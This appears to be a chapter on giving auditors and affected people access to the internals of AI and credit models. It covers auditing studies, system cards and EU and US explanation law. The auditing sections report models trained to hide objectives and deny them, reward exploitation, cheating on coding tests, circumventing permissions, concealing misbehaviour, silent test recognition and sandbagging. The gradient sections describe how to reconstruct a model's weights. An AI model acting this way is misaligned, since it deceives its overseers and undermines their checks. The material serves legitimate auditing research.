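The simplest way to give access is an interface that returns internal values as well as outputs. Even token scores can reveal part of a model's design. A language model's last step turns its final activations into one score for every token in its vocabulary. If it has 4,000 final activations and 50,000 tokens, each list of 50,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,000 patterns. An outsider who collects enough lists can find the number 4,000 by counting how many of the lists are independent. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that gradients and activations could reveal some of its weights.

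A single gradient of the log-odds reveals all three coefficients of the lender's regression. Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of a network's weights is probably safe to share, but the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the model. If an interface reports that a connection contributed 0.6 and that the unit behind it had an activation of 2, the weight must be 0.3. LRP calculates these products, so a full record of its calculations could reveal the weights. A developer could reduce the risk by releasing only the totals for each input variable, but then outsiders couldn't check the steps.

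Outsiders can also send their analysis code to whoever hosts the model. NNsight, a programming library, lets researchers write code that reads or changes activations at chosen points in a network. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, runs that code on models it hosts and returns the values the researchers asked for. NDIF hosts open models, so it mainly helps researchers who lack the hardware to run large ones. A company could use the same design to give de facto white-box access to a closed model, but it would have to limit what the code could return so that users couldn't retrieve the weights.

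Casper and colleagues describe a related proposal in which auditors develop their analysis with complete access to a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs it on the real model. This protects the real model's weights, but it may reveal the auditors' tests to the company, which could then prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can't observe or influence.

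On-site work gives auditors more freedom. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Casper and colleagues cite as a precedent, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Auditors at an AI company could work with the full weights on the company's own machines, under confidentiality agreements. They would still remember some of what they saw, and some evaluators work for several competing companies. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater leak risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

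Secure enclaves could protect both the company and the auditor. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware that runs an agreed program without letting the machine's operator read the data inside. The company supplies the model, the auditor supplies the tests, and only the agreed results come out, though these can still leak information if they are detailed enough. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

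### Open models as substitutes

Researchers can avoid these arrangements by studying models whose weights are public. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as publishing the weights of their most advanced models. Google DeepMind and xAI had published weights only for less advanced models. Anyone with enough hardware can apply almost every method in the table to models with public weights, though the training data is often not published.

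The findings are less certain to apply to closed models. Casper and colleagues report that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models. The open and closed models must therefore share some weaknesses, but that doesn't show that they compute their answers in the same way. Changing a network's design can be enough to change its procedure, as with the clock and pizza networks.

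Charnock and colleagues base their case for white-box access largely on open models, where such access has been most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and hidden abilities. It might be just as useful for closed models, but nobody can confirm this without white-box access to them.

An explanation of an open model is still useful as a hypothesis about a closed one. Gao and colleagues found a bracket circuit in a sparse model and used it to correctly predict a mistake that dense models also make. An outsider could run a similar test on a closed model with queries alone. If the closed model didn't make the predicted mistake, the explanation would probably not apply to it. If it did, the explanation would become more plausible, but a different mechanism could still be responsible.

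## What does opening a model add to questioning it from outside?

Access to a model's internals costs money and can expose trade secrets, so it should reveal something that ordinary queries can't. To test whether it does, researchers show the internals to some people or AI agents but not to others, and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

### People who can see the equation

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,250 people online to estimate apartment prices in New York. About a fifth worked alone, and the rest had help from a linear regression. The model used either two or eight input variables, and people saw its predictions either with or without its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the four versions of the model predicted the same price for all but one of them.

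For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-variable model with hidden coefficients. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model's answer.

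The last two apartments were chosen to make the model overestimate their prices. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

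Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In a third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and showing the coefficients no longer made a difference. In a fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it made better estimates, and showing them the coefficients made no significant difference. A lender could probably avoid the problem in similar ways, for instance by asking loan officers for their own judgement first.

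The coefficients were more useful to the researchers than to the participants. The researchers had designed the traps by noticing how much the model adds to its predicted price for a bathroom, which would have been harder to discover in a black box.

### Explanations and better decisions

Later studies have mostly found small benefits. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and offered them an additive model, showing its curves to only some of them. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 percent did so with the curves and 60.2 percent without. The average error was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much clearer effect, raising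 the share who used it from 51.1 to 73.9 percent.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the curves. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. Participants also saw the curves only at the start, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles. AI predictions with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with predictions alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 puts the average person who gets explanations ahead of about 54 percent of those who get only predictions. Without the studies at high risk of bias, that gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. Most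 of the studies explained models that people can't read directly, and all used classification tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about models like the lender's regression.

Results were more encouraging in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), where explanations in terms of concepts made lay people more accurate, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test) and a more accurate model helped them more than the explanations did. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could delegate predictions to an AI. Those given an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. Knowing how a model works may be more useful for deciding when to rely on it than for correcting a particular answer.

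### The search for a hidden objective

An auditor has a harder task than these participants, because nobody has told the auditor what to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and asked four teams of auditors to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

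Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Their agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internals. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Bricken and colleagues report that the internal tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

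Because the agent had both kinds of access, its success rate doesn't show how much an auditor could learn from the weights alone. A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), measured this by withholding the training data. According to the paper, earlier tools for looking inside a model had worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. The model in this experiment had one hidden motivation behind dozens of habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors identified the motivation less than 3 percent of the time, even with the earlier tools, and 12 to 15 percent of the time with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder.

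*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

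The result shows that auditors can find evidence of a hidden motivation in a model's activations without the training data. But those auditors failed at least 85 percent of the time. Someone studying an open model with secret training data is in the same position, and may learn much less from the weights than the success of the three teams might suggest.

### Internal tools against plain questioning

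Tools that examine a model's internals can look useful in a test only because nobody tried asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The decisions followed hidden decision trees that tested one to four of ten input variables. The researchers trained some models to give the true reasons for their decisions, some to give false reasons, and some to give none.

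AI agents each saw ten random cases with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in other cases. Some agents also received the model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Information used | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
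| Decisions and gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and a traced circuit | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Ten decisions, with a search for matching trees | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when the reasons were true, but when they were false it did slightly worse than not asking. Relevance patching, which gives each input variable a relevance score, was the best internal method in every column. It was especially good at showing which variables the hidden tree used. Its scores depended mainly on whether a variable was part of the rule, while most other internal methods' scores depended more on which variable it was.

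The program in the last row of the table weakens the case for internal access. It used no internals, but it knew that the rule was a decision tree and looked for trees that fitted the ten decisions. When the models gave false reasons, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Real auditors seldom know what form a rule takes, so they couldn't rely on this method. But they could choose their own queries, which the benchmark didn't allow, and could for example change one variable at a time.

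Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Then the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ that the other information doesn't. If $I$ is 0.02, for example, the gain is at most 10 percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't improve the predictions, even if it describes the computation perfectly.

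AuditBench is closer to a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent, and all three worked from outside, using a second language model to write many varied prompts. Much of the gain came from models trained on documents that described the hidden behaviour, and these models may be unusually easy to expose. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest group.

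A tool can find relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the features helped by pointing to AI regulation. The agent discovered the model's bias against it in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using each of two outside tools.

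The result of such a comparison also depends on the test models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more often a model's answers expressed its planted bias, the more often an auditor identified the bias from outside, with a correlation of 0.79. A benchmark made up of models that often express their bias will favour questioning.

### What system cards conclude from activations

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, reports that the company frequently uses tools that look inside a model in its system cards. The conclusions are often about what a model believed when it acted. In one card, Anthropic concluded that a model regarded getting around its permissions as a legitimate strategy, and in another that a model knew its clean-up code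 was hiding misbehaviour.

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the models recognised tests more often than their written reasoning showed. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that it recognised the test 16 percent of the time, though Claude never mentioned this. The figure was 26 percent on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1 percent in real conversations.

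These descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention phrases that the text doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements and tries to confirm them with other methods.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such readings help explain behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of language models, edited the prompts, and measured whether each edit changed the behaviour. AI agents then had to predict the effects of the edits. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the predictions.

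The tools usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Both were usually visible in the transcript already. The full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment can check, so the result doesn't show that the tools misdescribe the model's computation. But a statement about what a model believed often implies that it would have acted differently without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues consider such causal claims only suggestive when they are based on these tools. They add that most system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript, so it's hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

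### Questions that outputs can't settle

Testing a model from outside is enough to find out how it responds to particular inputs. An applicant who wants to know whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision only needs the model to score the application again with the smaller debt. Anyone who could query the models in Karvonen and colleagues' study could have answered every question in it by trying the edit. Internal analysis answers such questions more slowly and with less certainty than a direct test.

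Some questions can't be tested directly, such as whether the lender's network estimates ethnicity or whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A good test result is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, and the test's outputs can't establish that by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. This shows a limit of questioning, but not that internal tools would have succeeded.

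Examining a model's internals can also suggest where to look for behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Sheshadri and colleagues describe research in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training. It inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The comparison requires access to both versions of the model, which an outside auditor may not have.

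An auditor can check an interpretation of activations by changing them, as in the Dallas example. If altering a unit that seems to represent ethnicity changes applicants' scores, the network uses that unit's value. The auditor still has to show that the value represents ethnicity and not merely the applicant's neighbourhood.

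## Who can demand access, and what may stay secret?

An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know why, while the lender may not want competitors to learn how its model works. EU law recognises both interests. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to its introductory recitals, this right should not harm trade secrets. Edwards and Veale think a similar exception in the previous data protection law probably explains why people hardly used the right.

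They suggest using pedagogical explanations to avoid the conflict, since these let the lender keep its equation or weights secret. If a company sells access to its model through an online interface, outsiders may be able to build such explanations without its approval.

Explanations built only from queries protect the lender's secret better but tell the applicant less. A simple model that imitates the lender's leaves out unusual cases, and no number of queries can show whether a network estimates ethnicity as a step in calculating a score. Edwards and Veale also ask why anyone would need the opaque model if a more explainable one were similarly accurate.

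They doubt that individual rights will achieve much in any case, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them. They would rather see regulators and civil society groups review whole systems. EU law has since given individuals a stronger right and authorities new powers.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what explanation a person can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming a trade secret.

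The company lost in 2019, but CK still got no proper explanation. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. When she tried to enforce the judgment, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already told her enough.

A Viennese court then asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list came close to the full model: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let CK check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year.

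The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, which settled a question that was still open when Edwards and Veale wrote. Even if its model is complex, the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough by itself, because most people couldn't understand it.

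The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the lender uses its regression and approves anyone whose log-odds are at least zero. The applicant, with an income of 30 thousand and a debt of 12 thousand, scores −0.3. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.05, and each thousand less of debt adds 0.10. The lender could tell the applicant that an income of 36 thousand or a debt of 9 thousand would have led to approval. It can find both figures by querying the model, so a pedagogical explanation may satisfy the Court.

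An explanation based on an imitation of the model seems riskier. If the imitation refuses an applicant because of debt and the real model refuses them because of missed payments, the lender hasn't described the procedure it "actually applied". The Court didn't discuss imitations, so this is an inference from its wording.

The Court held that a company can't refuse to explain merely by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, though not directly to the customer. The court or authority then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out laws like Austria's, which generally denied people access when granting it would compromise a trade secret.

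CK is therefore entitled to an explanation she can understand, but not necessarily to the model. Without the model, it is hard for her to detect a false explanation, which was the Viennese court's main worry. The court or authority that receives the secret information is better placed to detect one, if it has the expertise.

French law goes further for decisions by public bodies. It lets people ask for the parameters an algorithm applied to their case and, where relevant, the weight of each (Edwards and Veale, 2018, *Enslaving the Algorithm*). This is close to a decompositional explanation, although legally protected secrets are exempt.

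### Reasons without the model in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a person took part in the decision. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, those reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used. A lender can't just tell applicants that their score was too low. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

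The loan applicant might therefore learn that missed payments were the main reason without learning how many the lender would have accepted. The EU right should give people more detail, but the American duty is easier to use because the lender must tell people the reasons or at least tell them they can ask.

American law treats secret scores differently when a public body uses them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that the school district had used as grounds for dismissing teachers. A software company, SAS, had calculated the scores from their pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers could not recalculate their scores.

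The judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He wrote that if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secret intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers couldn't verify.

This approach protects both sides better than a partial explanation does, since the company keeps its secret and nobody loses a job because of it. However, the teachers relied on a constitutional right to fair treatment by public bodies. That right would not help someone refused a loan by a private lender.

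### Who may look inside under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives different people different kinds of access. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed part of the Act, so it is harder to tell from the text when each right takes practical effect.

| Who | What they can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected (GDPR, Article 15) | An intelligible account of the procedure actually applied | May 2018 |
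| Person affected (AI Act, Article 86) | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Documentation and data sets, and source code as a last resort | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| European Commission (Article 92) | Access to a general-purpose model, including source code | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 covers decisions that someone makes using the output of a listed high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer that bought the system may have only black-box access to it, which limits the explanation it can give. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation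 under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

Market surveillance authorities check whether products comply with EU law. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under Article 74, the developer of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where the authority needs them for its work. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

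The Commission's power covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model either to check compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

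Source code alone is of limited use for a decompositional explanation. It shows how a network's layers connect, but the weights are usually in a separate file. Neither article mentions weights, though the reference to other technical means may cover them. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft rules for enforcing the Act would let the Commission inspect weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

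*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Digital Omnibus, gives the European Commission's AI Office further powers. The office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect business premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties on companies that don't cooperate with an investigation. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National supervisors remain responsible for most banks' credit models.

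Under the amendment, an equality body investigating whether the lender's network estimates ethnicity can ask the market surveillance authority for any documents that the Act requires. The authority must obtain them from the lender if necessary. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws, but the Act doesn't give it direct access to the network.

### Rights that apply before their conditions do

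Articles 74, 86 and 92 belong to Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended Article 113. The delayed sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay doesn't affect Article 92, but it makes Article 86 unclear. People already have a right to explanations of decisions based on high-risk systems, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't yet apply. The amended text doesn't settle whether that right can be used in the meantime. A lender could argue that it doesn't have to explain its decisions under Article 86 until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the list of uses, which includes credit scoring.

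Article 74 lets an authority demand source code only to check requirements that don't yet apply, so for credit scoring this power probably has no practical use before December 2027.

Even then, the amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that starts using a model in November 2027 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 unless it significantly changes the design. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. None of this affects the GDPR, so the right that CK won under it is more dependable for now.

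### How much do explanations give away?

The case for secrecy assumes that explanations help competitors copy a model. For the lender's regression, they do. Anyone who has exact scores for four suitable applicants can find the whole equation:

| Income | Debt | Missed payments | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 2 | −0.3 |
| 40 | 12 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 30 | 12 | 1 | 0.5 |

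Between the first two rows, income rises by 10 and the score by 0.5, so the coefficient of income is 0.05. The third row gives −0.10 for debt, the fourth gives −0.80 for missed payments, and any row then gives the constant. Rounding offers little protection. If the lender reports only rounded repayment probabilities of 43 and 55 percent for the first two applicants, the estimated coefficient of income is still 0.048.

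Hiding the scores doesn't fully solve the problem either. When the lender tells an applicant that an income of 36 thousand or a debt of 9 thousand would have been enough, it reveals that 6 thousand of income counts as much as 3 thousand of debt, so debt has twice the weight of income. The Court suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough for CK. It can reveal the relative size of the coefficients, but not their absolute size.

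Neural networks take more work to copy, but access to their gradients speeds up the copying. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proves that someone who can request gradients at chosen inputs can reconstruct a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The number of requests needed doesn't depend on the number of input variables.

The lender's network with two hidden units shows why. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 12, the gradient is 1 for income and −6 for debt. With a debt of 8, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt. Only the second hidden unit, which is on when debt is above 10, has switched off. The difference between the gradients, 0 for income and −4 for debt, is therefore that unit's contribution. Income has no effect on the unit, which subtracts 4 points per thousand of debt. A single pair of gradients reveals the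 unit's effect for every input variable, whereas someone with only scores would have to test each variable separately.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, compares how many requests an attacker needs with gradients and with only predictions. For a network with $h$ hidden units and $d$ input variables, under certain assumptions, the number of gradient requests grows no faster than $h \log h$, while the number of prediction requests is at least on the order of $dh$. With 100 hidden units and 1,000 input variables, ignoring constant factors, the attacker needs a few hundred gradient requests or 100,000 prediction requests.

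In experiments, copying a model also took fewer requests when they returned gradients instead of predictions. *SoK* reports that a copy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 requests for gradients, compared with 1,000 for predictions. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of requests about tenfold, but the target accuracy was lower.

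Edwards and Veale are less worried. They argue that outsiders can't easily use pedagogical explanations to build an equally good model, and that any copy would work only for people similar to those who received the explanations. Their argument is reasonable for a complex network. The gradients of 1 and −6 describe the lender's network only for applicants in the same region, and an ordinary applicant gets one explanation, not hundreds at inputs of their choice. But the argument is wrong for a linear model, which applies the same equation to everyone.

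The risk also depends on how people receive explanations. Edwards and Veale recommend letting people explore a model interactively, for example by trying different figures to see how their credit score would change. Such a tool would help applicants, but it would also let a competitor choose inputs and collect the exact outputs needed to copy the model. They suggest statistical limits on how much a company explains to any one person or organisation, though several people could still pool their answers.

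They do call another fear overstated, which is that people will use explanations to game the system. Their main example is criminal sentencing, where they doubt that people would change their behaviour to get a better score. Credit is a harder case, since borrowers can already raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits.

The models that are easiest to explain are also the hardest to keep secret. This may also weaken a lender's claim to legal protection. The EU's trade secrets directive protects information only if people in the field can't readily obtain it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender that publishes exact scores from a three-variable equation may struggle to meet either condition.
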